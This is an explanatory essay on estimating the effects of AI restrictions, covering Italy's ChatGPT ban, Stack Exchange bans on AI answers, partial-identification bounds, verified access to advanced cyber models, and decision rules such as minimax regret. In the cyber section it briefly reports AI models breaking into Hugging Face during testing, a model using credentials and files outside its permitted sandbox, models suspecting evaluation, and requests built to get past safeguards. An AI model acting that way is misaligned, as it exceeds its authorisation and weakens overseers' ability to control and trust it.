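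In the check on earlier trends, Italian output relative to the comparison group was 6% to 7% higher in the two earliest weeks than in the last week before the ban. No earlier week differed significantly from that last week, but the data are too noisy to rule out a drift of this size, which would be as large as the estimated effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. According to Bonabi and colleagues, that study compared the four days before the ban with the first four days after it began. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15.2% among users in the newest quarter of accounts. They prefer a longer window mainly because four days is very short for software projects. Even so, the disagreement shows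 how much the result can depend on the period studied.

Some Italians presumably reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, so the estimate may understate the effect of losing access completely. Bonabi and colleagues got similar results from the first week alone, when they expected few people to have found a way around the ban. An estimate that includes some evasion is more useful to a government considering its own ban, since its citizens could evade a ban too.

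### Bans on AI-written answers at Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange has nearly 180 communities, each devoted to a subject and run largely by volunteer moderators. Eighteen of them banned answers written with AI, but users could still consult ChatGPT elsewhere. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched 15 of the 18 with 85 communities that had no ban, using characteristics such as age, subject and number of questions, and followed them all from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

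Questions reportedly rose by 13% after a ban, while the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points (reported as 3.3%). (The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted.) The average share was about 16%, so this was a relative fall of roughly a fifth. The number of answers per question did not change significantly.

The effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The table shows the published estimates for questions as percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale on which 0.13 corresponds to about 14%. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

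| Communities | Questions, main method | Questions, alternative method | Accepted answer within eight hours, main method | Accepted answer within eight hours, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +14%* | +7% | −3.3 points* | −2.3 points |
| STEM | +6% | 0% | −0.7 points | +3.8 points |
| Other subjects | +25%* | +18%* | −6.7 points* | −11.4 points* |

Because the bans started on different dates, the main method partly compares communities that introduced a ban late with communities that already had one. This can bias the result if a ban's effect changes over time. The alternative method, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, avoids this problem by comparing each banned community only with communities that did not yet have a ban. It shows no significant effect across all communities, so the figures of 13% and 3.3 points are much less secure than the findings for non-STEM subjects.

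For those subjects, the extra questions did not make up for the slower answers. In a community with 100 questions a week, an average of 19.5%, or about 20, would get an accepted answer in time without the ban. With the ban, there would be 125 questions, and 12.8% of them, or 16, would get an accepted answer in time.

An AI detector flagged only 3.6% of the 230,000 answers in the sample. Detectors miss some AI text, but a change in so few answers could hardly have produced a 25% rise in questions by itself. Ma and colleagues argue that a ban also signals to users that a person will answer them. They found that questions outside STEM became longer, more subjective and more concerned with social matters.

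Wang and Zheng (2024), in a working paper that Ma and colleagues discuss, found that bans reduced both questions and answers. Their data came mostly from Stack Overflow, a large programming community. They attribute part of the fall in questions to the fall in answers, since people have less reason to ask when fewer users reply. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Ma and colleagues' results for STEM communities are compatible with anything from a 9% fall in questions to a 24% rise. A moderator of a programming community without a ban would be unwise to expect the average increase of 13%.

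### The mixture bound

Manski's bounds for a pilot that covers only some users also apply to bans, because a full population is a mixture of the places studied and the rest. Let p be the share of communities that had a ban, e the average effect on them, and n the average outcome in the others today. Let v be the outcome the others would have under a ban. The effect of having a ban everywhere, compared with having none, is

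p × e + (1 − p) × (v − n).

As with the no-assumption bounds, v can take any value between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the matched Stack Exchange sample, p is 0.15, e is −3.3 percentage points and n is about 16%. Banning AI answers in all 100 communities would change the average share of timely answers, with each community counted equally, by between −14 and +71 percentage points. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of the communities had no ban.

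The formula gives no upper bound for the number of questions, because that number has no maximum. For a single community without a ban, p is zero, so the experience of the other 15 does not narrow the range. Even the known part of the formula relies on the parallel trends assumption, because e is a difference-in-differences estimate.

### Allowing places to differ by a limited amount

In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) offer a compromise between assuming that places are alike and assuming nothing. Right-to-carry laws make it easier for people in US states to carry concealed guns, and dozens of studies had reached conflicting results about their effect on crime. In *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*, Horowitz (2005) had found the estimates sensitive to fairly small changes in the data and models, and saw little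 prospect of settling the matter with observational data. Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) also found that estimates varied greatly between models, and that the laws' effects seemed to differ between counties and over time.

Manski and Pepper studied violent and property crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois using bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how much outcomes may differ between places and periods. To see how such limits work, suppose a state adopts a right-to-carry law and its murder rate rises from 8 to 9 per 100,000 people, while the rate in a neighbouring state without the law rises from 10 to 12. An analyst could compare the two states in three ways.

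| Comparison | Effect if there is no other difference | Difference allowed | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same state before and after | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 to +2.5 |
| The two states after the law | −3 | 3.5 | −6.5 to +0.5 |
| The change in one state minus the change in the other | −1 | 1 | −2 to 0 |

If the analyst allows no difference, the same four murder rates imply that the law raises murders by 1, lowers them by 3 or lowers them by 1, depending on the assumption. At most one of these can be right. With the differences in the table, all three assumptions can hold together, and the effect must lie between −0.5 and 0, so the law does not increase murders. If the trends could differ by 2 instead of 1, the combined range would be −0.5 to +0.5, and the direction of the effect would be unknown.

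The same approach relaxes the parallel-trends assumption for Italy. If Italian output could have drifted from the comparison group by up to 2 percentage points for other reasons, the ban's effect was between −8.4% and −4.4%. If it could have drifted by more than 6.4 points, the ban may have had no effect. After allowing for sampling error, a possible drift of just over 2 points would be enough to leave open that the ban had no effect.

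An analyst can also limit how much a ban's effect differs between places. Let k be the largest allowed difference between the average effect in communities that had a ban and the average effect in those that did not. The effect of a ban everywhere then lies between

e − (1 − p) × k and e + (1 − p) × k.

The next table applies this to timely answers at Stack Exchange, with invented values of k.

| Largest allowed difference in effect (k) | Effect of a ban in all 100 communities |
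|---|---|
| 0 | −3.3 points |
| 2 points | −5.0 to −1.6 |
| 3.9 points | −6.6 to 0 |
| 6 points | −8.4 to +1.8 |
| No limit | −14 to +71 |

A limit of 6 points gives a far narrower range than the mixture bound, but the limit must be below 3.9 points to conclude that a universal ban would slow answers down. A limit that low would be hard to defend for a mixture of subjects, because the effects in STEM and non-STEM communities already differ by 6 points in the main estimates. Estimating the effect separately for each type of community would help, although each estimate would come from only a few bans. The table also leaves out sampling error. The 95% interval for e runs from −6.2 to −0.4, so a k of about half a point is enough to leave the direction uncertain once sampling error is included.

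Data can show that k is too low but not that it is high enough, as with the smoothness limit for the risk score in Dane County. The Italian study suggests one way to choose a limit. Bonabi and colleagues estimated that the ban changed output by −15.2% among the newest users, −5.0% among the middle half and +0.4% among the longest-standing users. If the effect depended only on experience, the overall effect in any country would be a weighted average of these figures, between −15.2% and +0.4%. A government could narrow the range further by counting its own new and experienced developers. It would still have to assume that a new developer in Lisbon responds like one in Milan, and the estimates for each group are noisy.

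### Communities that chose a ban

Matching gives communities with a ban a fair comparison group, but it does not make them representative of communities that decided against one. Moderators at Stack Exchange introduced bans because they and their users worried about unreliable answers and losing contact with real people. Users with those worries are the most likely to ask more questions after a ban. Ma and colleagues found significant changes only in communities where users were already well aware of AI-written content. Many communities without a ban may have few users who would notice one.

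The effects also depended on how well ChatGPT could answer a community's questions. Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT 1,612 old questions and had two people rate its answers from 1 to 5. In communities where it did relatively badly, a ban increased the number of questions by about 25% and had no significant effect on timely answers. Where it did relatively well, a ban reduced the share of timely answers by 5.1 percentage points and did not significantly increase the number of questions. A community considering a ban could first repeat this test on its own questions. It would have to use current AI models, because the study's ratings of an older ChatGPT would be out of date.

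The evidence that social communities respond differently is weaker. The increase in questions was statistically significant only in communities where people used more socially oriented language. But the estimated increase was slightly larger in the less social group (15%, compared with 12%), and the difference between the groups was not significant. A community's sociability alone is therefore not a good reason to expect a ban to attract more questions.

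Enforcement could differ too. Moderators who chose a ban had a reason to remove AI-written answers and suspend the people who posted them. If Stack Exchange imposed the rule on every community, some moderators would have to enforce a ban they had opposed, and might do so half-heartedly. Estimates from voluntary bans could then overstate the effects of a compulsory one.

Italian developers did not choose their ban, and the government imposed it over privacy concerns rather than anything to do with programming. This makes it less likely that Italy had a ban because its developers would respond to one unusually. But data from one country cannot show how much the effect varies between countries.

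### A month without ChatGPT and a permanent ban

A permanent ban could reduce output by more than a temporary one. People can postpone some work for four weeks and catch up later, but under a permanent ban they would have to do it without the tool or give it up. Developers might also end up with narrower skills if they learned more slowly for years. Among users with moderate experience, the number of new languages fell by 15.2% during the temporary ban.

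The effect could equally shrink as people found other tools or went back to older ways of working. Bonabi and colleagues checked three rival chatbots and found that none was available in Italy until after the study ended. They also saw no sign that developers switched to GitHub Copilot, which at the time could only complete code, not hold a conversation. A permanent ban on one product would give people more time to switch and competitors a reason to attract them, but a permanent ban on all such products would remove those alternatives, which the Italian ban did not do.

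The weekly figures do not show whether the effect is more likely to grow or shrink over time. Output was lower by 7.9% in the first week of the ban, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Four noisy numbers with no clear trend are a poor basis for a long forecast. If the effect could drift by 1 percentage point a month in either direction, a starting effect of −6.4% could end up anywhere from −18.4% to +5.6% after a year.

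The Stack Exchange study covers at most about four months of any ban. Ma and colleagues warn that questions left unanswered or answered late could eventually discourage people. The early rise in questions might then reverse, but the study's data end in April 2023 and could not show a later reversal.

### Credible estimates and useful ones

Economists disagree about how much such studies should count in a policy decision. Many follow the social scientist Donald Campbell, who held that researchers should first ask whether a study is right about the people in it, and only then whether its findings apply to others. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called the turn towards experiments and similar designs a "credibility revolution".

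Manski argues that this order of priorities sacrifices policy relevance. Even when parallel trends hold, difference-in-differences gives the average effect only where the policy changed. He says researchers then discuss other places in a few sentences at the end of a paper and never calculate how much the effect might differ there. He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

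The two studies of AI bans partly fit this description. Ma and colleagues advise that a ban can be effective for communities that want more questions, and separately urge caution about applying their results to other settings and future AI tools. Bonabi and colleagues advise managers on training and staffing. Neither study gives a range for the effect a ban would have in a place without one.

Manski reports two defences of studying a narrower group. In research on the Vietnam draft, Angrist estimated how military service affected the earnings of the men who were drafted. He argued that this effect mattered to a debate over whether veterans received adequate compensation. Joseph Fleiss, who wrote a textbook on statistics in epidemiology, accepted that some studies of past disease were useless for public health policy but valued them for advancing knowledge.

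Angrist's defence applies well to a decision about an existing ban. A Stack Exchange community deciding whether to keep its ban wants to know what the ban has done there, and an average over 15 such communities is fairly close to that. Fleiss's defence does not help someone who has to decide now. Despite Manski's criticism, Campbell's priorities also have a practical advantage, because any error in e carries over to the bounds for everywhere else. For Stack Exchange, switching to the alternative method changes e from −3.3 to −2.3 points. The largest k at which we can still conclude that a universal ban would slow answers then falls from 3.9 points to 2.7, even before allowing for sampling error.

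## Limiting who may use advanced cyber capabilities

Italy's ban blocked everyone there from ChatGPT, but a government could instead leave a model on the market and limit who may use its most dangerous capabilities. The leading AI models of late 2026 can find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. The untested restriction here would legally require every developer to verify users before giving them these advanced cyber capabilities. Some companies already do this voluntarily, but their records are of little help in predicting what the requirement would achieve.

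### Voluntary limits in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is broadly available, but *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

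Other security professionals can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Its Blue tier offers general models with looser safeguards, and its Red tier offers models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that in November OpenAI offered a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers.

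Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks high-risk cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other version, which is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
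| Red Team Access | Authorised tests that imitate attacks | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic generally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified security teams in the US public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

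The US government briefly imposed a limit in June, when it told Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mediafax's *Modelul AI Mythos de la Anthropic a identificat vulnerabilități în sisteme clasificate*. It later lifted the controls on Mythos 5. This episode is a poor guide to the effects of a universal duty because the order covered only one developer. More than 100 security experts and industry representatives had signed a letter asking for a review of the restrictions, arguing that other companies' models could also find software flaws.

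Requiring all developers to verify customers would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic unless the law set a higher standard than theirs. Most of the effect would come from developers that offer similar capabilities without checks. Predicting that effect from the two companies' experience is hard for the same reason as predicting the effect of a compulsory ban from communities that chose one. There are also no records of what happens when the strongest models are available without restrictions. The general public has never had direct access to Mythos, so nobody knows how much harm unverified customers would do with it.

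### Detected misuse and total misuse

A developer's misuse report counts the cases it detected. If D is the number of detected cases, all of them genuine, and d is the share of misuse that the developer detects, then

total misuse = D / d.

Suppose a developer finds 50 serious cases of misuse in a year. If it detects between 10% and 50% of cases, the total is between 100 and 500. If it might detect only 1%, the total could be 5,000. The developer can be sure only that there were at least 50, because undetected cases look like ordinary sessions in its records. Verifying users can't prevent more cases than the total, so its largest possible benefit is as uncertain as the detection rate.

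The developer can estimate d by planting examples of misuse and counting how many its monitors catch. OpenAI ran a similar test of refusals, using requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But these rates apply only to those requests. Real attackers look for methods the company doesn't know about, so a rate based on known methods probably overstates d and makes the estimate of total misuse too low.

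A duty to verify users could also change the detection rate d, because developers would know more about their customers and might keep more data. If misuse fell from 1,000 cases to 600 while d rose from 5% to 15%, detected cases would rise from 50 to 90, and the duty would appear to have failed. The opposite error is possible if attackers switch to open-weight models. Developers cannot monitor copies that run on private computers, so reported misuse would fall even if total misuse did not.

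Better reporting would only partly solve this. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents. These reports could give a regulator a more complete D, but the regulator would still have to estimate d.

### What an absence of disasters shows

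Governments worry most about attacks so severe that none may appear in the records. An absence of events still limits how common they can be. If each session independently has a probability q of leading to a disaster, the probability of no disaster in n sessions is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq).

The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n.

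With 10 million sessions and no disaster, q could be as high as 3 in 10 million, which would lead to about 300 disasters in a billion future sessions. But q could also be zero, so even if verification could stop every such disaster, it might prevent anywhere from zero to about 300. To reduce the upper limit on q to one disaster per billion sessions, a developer would need 3 billion sessions without a disaster.

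This calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed each disaster and linked it to the developer's model. A power cut is easy to notice, but investigators may never learn which AI model the attackers used. If they would trace only a tenth of disasters to the model, the limit is ten times as high, and a billion sessions could lead to 3,000 disasters.

Sessions may not be independent, either. Someone could discover a way around a model's safeguards and share it with hundreds of others, leading to many dangerous sessions at once. It might then be better to count periods than sessions. If each quarter independently has the same chance of such a breach, four quarters without one put the 95% upper limit on that chance at 53%, even if those quarters included millions of harmless sessions. This limit comes from the exact formula, which is needed when n is so small.

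### Records from weaker models

Even a long, complete record may describe models that could not have caused the harm in question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. The institute then saw some of its largest jumps so far in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Progress continued, with Mythos 5.1 scoring 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scoring 76.3% on a test of planning and carrying out simulated operations.

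Sessions with a model that could not carry out an attack provide no evidence about a model that can. If only 200,000 of the 10 million sessions in the illustration used a sufficiently capable model, n is 200,000, and a billion future sessions could lead to 15,000 disasters instead of 300.

An analyst could keep the whole record by assuming that the new model's disaster rate is at most k times the old one's. If k is 10, the limit is 3,000 disasters per billion sessions. This is a bounded-variation assumption, like those for places with and without a ban, and the analyst cannot estimate k from the old records. Test scores can be a poor guide to k, because a small gain in skill can make a large difference to a long task. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A stronger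 model may also attract attackers who had no use for the old one.

### The most that a rule for customers could prevent

The total amount of harm is very uncertain, but a duty to verify customers can directly prevent only the part done through customers' accounts. If H is the number of serious incidents and c is the share that came through such accounts, the duty can directly prevent at most c × H incidents.

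Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them with reduced cyber refusals. No customer was involved, so even a perfect check on customers would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people who use a model and a model that takes unauthorised actions, and says the second danger also exists during development.

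Suppose there are 100 serious incidents in a year. Developers' own agents cause 15, people running open-weight models cause 45, and 40 come through customers' accounts. Verifying customers can directly prevent at most 40. If there are another 20 incidents whose source investigators cannot identify, the maximum rises to 60. The actual benefit would be smaller, because some attackers would pass the checks or take over a verified customer's account, and others would switch to a different model. An honest customer's agent could also exceed its instructions after the customer passed every check.

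Counting all incidents before and after the law would mix up these causes. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If an improvement like this reduced accidents just as a verification duty took effect, total incidents would fall even if verification had stopped nobody.

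The ceiling also holds only if the duty doesn't reduce harm elsewhere. The duty might make distillation (training another model on a leading model's outputs) harder. If open-weight developers relied on distillation, verification could slow them down and prevent some of the 45 incidents in the illustration. An analyst who thinks this likely should add the prevented incidents to the ceiling.

The duty could instead increase harm by keeping defenders from using the best tools. Participants in an Anthropic programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that experts had rated more than 33,000 of the programme's findings as critical or high severity. Nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented, but these figures make it hard to assume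 that restricting access never increases harm.

How many defenders would lose access depends on the checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Some security researchers say that even Daybreak's Blue tier leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky cyber work from routine work, and that broad checks could drive innovators out of the field. It accepts that checks may be reasonable for early access to the most advanced systems. It also favours testing heavier penalties, stronger enforcement and better security practices first. If those measures would prevent many of the same attacks, verification would add less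 benefit on top of them than it would on its own.

### How open-weight models limit the benefit

Verification is no longer much of an obstacle to attackers once they can download an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company's early limits on access gave defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached malicious users.

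In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this window at 4 to 7 months. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

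If a duty prevents g attacks a month until open-weight models catch up after G months, it prevents at most g × G attacks for that generation of models. If g is 5, an invented figure, and G is 4 to 7 months, AISI's range, the limit is 20 to 35 attacks. If the duty takes effect three months after the model's release, the limit falls to between 5 and 20. But open-weight models have to catch up again with each stronger model, so a permanent duty could keep the most recent 4 to 7 months of progress from unverified customers for as long as open-weight models lag that far behind.

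The gap is uncertain in both directions. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be closer than its figures suggest. It also had few long simulations and treats the 7-month result as weaker evidence than the results from shorter tasks. Above all, it does not claim that open-weight models will match the April 2026 jump equally fast. The Decoder reports that in a later test by the British and US institutes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. The present gap cannot be measured in months until an open-weight model reaches the higher score, so it may turn out to be longer than 7 months.

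Catching up may not end the benefit immediately. Some attackers may lack the skill or hardware to run a large model. Defenders may also have repaired many of the flaws by then, so some attacks would never happen and g × G would be too low. The amount they repair depends on staff as well as AI. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic expects checking reported flaws to increasingly be the bottleneck.

Requiring every developer to verify its users might also prevent open-weight models from catching up. Developers cannot verify people who get a copy from someone else, so the requirement would in practice ban the release of open-weight models with advanced cyber capabilities. But the leading open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies, which other countries' laws might not bind.

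### Evidence from simulated attacks

Researchers can let models attack invented computer networks, which provides data on powerful models without waiting for real disasters. To see what such tests can add, let A be the number of attacks that people would attempt through accounts that verification would deny them. Let s₀ be the share that succeed with the advanced model and s₁ the share that would succeed with the attackers' next best option. If they attempt the same attacks either way, the duty prevents

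A × (s₀ − s₁)

successful attacks. Tests can estimate s₀ and s₁ because researchers can run both models on the same networks.

Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 make five attempts at each of ten simulated operations under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
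| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The tiers clearly changed what the model would do in these tests. But by the 3/n rule, no successes in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 6%. If repeated attempts at the same operation tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%. A real attacker who was blocked could also reword the request or try another model, so the success rate of zero in the unverified tier is not an estimate of s₁.

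Simulated success rates apply to real attacks only if the simulated networks are about as hard to attack as real ones. AISI's longest published example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. But AISI's simulations do not yet include active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so models probably succeed more often in them than they would against a well-protected company.

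The testers also have to use the models roughly as attackers would, but attackers may be less skilled or more persistent than AISI's staff. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model, so an attacker could make almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 for the same money. Comparing the success rates of single attempts may therefore underestimate s₁.

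Finally, a model has to behave in the test as it would in real use. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did, and said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may refuse more often than usual, or less often if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

An analyst can allow for such differences. Suppose the simulated success rates are 30% with the advanced model and 10% with the next best option, and real defences reduce both by the same factor, somewhere between 2 and 10. The difference in real success rates is then between 2 and 10 percentage points. This range depends on the factor being the same for both. Real defences might instead halve the advanced model's success rate and reduce the other to zero, which would make the difference 15 points.

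Simulations cannot estimate A, because it depends on how many people want to attack and whether verification would stop them. In the illustration with a common factor, if A is between 50 and 500 a year, the duty prevents between 1 and 50 successful attacks. Counting rejected applications to Daybreak or Anthropic's programme would be a poor way to estimate A, because an attacker who expects to fail the checks has little reason to apply.

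## Choosing a restriction when only bounds are known

A government might know only that verifying the users of advanced AI models would prevent between 1 and 50 successful cyberattacks a year. Whether that is enough to decide on requiring verification depends on how bad the drawbacks are. If they are as bad as 60 attacks a year, the government should reject the requirement, because even the largest possible benefit is too small. If they are as bad as half an attack, it should require verification. If they are as bad as 10 attacks, either choice could be better, and the government needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

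### When bounds settle a choice

Comparing a restriction with the status quo is easiest after subtracting its drawbacks from its benefits, so that a positive net effect means the restriction is better and a negative one means it is worse. Bounds that exclude zero are then enough to choose between the two, however wide they are. For example, a restriction with a net effect between +0.1 and +0.9 is worth having, even though the upper bound is nine times the lower.

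Bounds that include zero may still be good enough for a regulator to act on if neither choice could lead to much regret (the welfare lost compared with the best choice). If the effect lies between −0.01 and +0.01 per case, for example, neither choice can have a regret above 0.01 per case. But the total regret can still be large if there are many cases. With a billion sessions a year, even an effect between −0.001 and +0.001 per session means the wrong choice could lose up to a million units of welfare a year, and the regulator can't tell from the bounds which choice is wrong.

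D'Adamo (2021) points out in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* that knowing the direction of the effect in each group is enough to choose a restriction only if the rule can treat each group separately. Suppose a restriction helps each child by 0.1 to 0.5 and harms each adult by 0.1 to 0.2. If a company can check ages, it should restrict children only. If it can't, and half of its users are children, the average effect of restricting everyone is between −0.05 and +0.2, so the bounds don't show whether restricting everyone is better than restricting no one.

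The answer also depends on how much weight the regulator gives each group's welfare. In the same example, a regulator who gives a child's welfare three times the weight of an adult's should restrict everyone, because even the smallest possible gain to children (3 × 0.1) exceeds the largest possible loss to adults (0.2). Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, studies the general problem. When effects are only partially identified, an analyst can usually rank some pairs of policies but not others. Which pairs can be ranked depends on the assumptions, the feasible policies and how the decision-maker weighs different people's welfare.

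### Three rules applied to one restriction

Suppose the status quo yields 0 and a restriction has an effect between −0.2 and +0.6 per case. Three common rules for choosing between them give three different answers.

Maximising expected welfare requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible effects. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average effect is +0.2, so the regulator should restrict every case. If only the two extreme values are possible, restricting is better if the probability of +0.6 is above 25%.

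The maximin rule, which Ben-Michael and colleagues used for Dane County, chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst case is −0.2 with the restriction and 0 without it, so under this rule the regulator should keep the status quo. When the result of the status quo is known, maximin rules out every restriction that could do any net harm, even one with a range from −0.001 to +0.6.

Under the minimax-regret rule, the regulator chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the regulator does nothing and the effect would have been +0.6, the regret is 0.6. If the regulator restricts every case and the effect is −0.2, the regret is 0.2. Of these two options, restricting every case is better under this rule.

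A regulator who can restrict a randomly chosen share of cases can do better still. Let δ be that share. If the true effect is +0.6, the unrestricted cases miss out on it, and the regret is 0.6 × (1 − δ). If the true effect is −0.2, the restricted cases suffer it, and the regret is 0.2 × δ. Raising δ lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

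0.6 × (1 − δ) = 0.2 × δ, which gives δ = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The maximum regret is then 0.15. In general, the best share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss.

| Share of cases restricted | Welfare if the effect is −0.2 | Welfare if the effect is +0.6 | Maximum regret | Expected welfare if all effects in the range are equally likely |
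|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 75% | −0.15 | +0.45 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| 100% | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests picturing regret as the compensation a government would owe everyone it treated wrongly for what they lost. Maximum regret is the most it could owe. If it restricts 750 of 1,000 people, it could owe at most 150, either because the 750 restricted people lost 0.2 each or because the 250 unrestricted people missed out on 0.6 each.

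### The case for restricting only some cases

Manski calls this diversified treatment and compares it to an investor spreading money across several assets. A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, imposing a restriction that does harm and failing to impose one that would help. A regulator that restricts everybody or nobody rules out one kind of mistake but risks making the other for the entire population. A regulator that restricts only some people always makes one of the two mistakes for part of the population, but never for all of it.

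The share of cases to restrict depends on how the regulator measures welfare. Suppose welfare is 1 under the status quo and between 0.8 and 1.6 under the restriction, and the regulator cares about the logarithm of welfare, which gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. Under Manski's formula for this situation, the regulator would restrict about 65% of cases instead of 75%.

The most common objection is that diversification treats similar people differently. Manski reports that diversification is uncontroversial for investors and firms but controversial when applied to people. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different ones. That will satisfy some critics, but someone harmed by an AI system that the regulator's lottery left unrestricted may not care that the lottery was fair. Some restrictions also can't be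 divided. A legislature can't make an act a crime for a random 75% of citizens, so it has to choose between full adoption and none. In the illustration, minimax regret favours full adoption.

Spillovers are a more serious problem for AI. The 75% figure assumes that restricting three-quarters of cases produces three-quarters of the effect. If a company removes a feature from 75% of accounts, blocked users may borrow an account that still has it. Suppose the true effect of full adoption is +0.6 and this borrowing reduces the gain from the partial restriction from 0.45 to 0.225. The regret is then 0.375, which is worse than the 0.2 for restricting everyone. The partial restriction is better only if its gain would exceed 0.4. One remedy is to restrict whole groups that have little contact with each other, such as schools or regions. This works better for a classroom tool than for an image generator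 that anyone can reach online.

### How the list of options affects regret

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change which option it selects, even if nobody would pick the new one. Suppose the restriction in the illustration applies to everyone or no one and does harm only if a rival service is popular and dangerous. The government could regulate the rival instead, which would yield +0.5 in that case and −0.2 otherwise.

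| Option | Regret if the restriction's effect is −0.2 | Regret if the restriction's effect is +0.6 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full restriction | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Regulating the rival | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding the new option changes the best choice from full restriction to doing nothing, although the facts about those two options haven't changed. Maximin and expected welfare do not have this problem.

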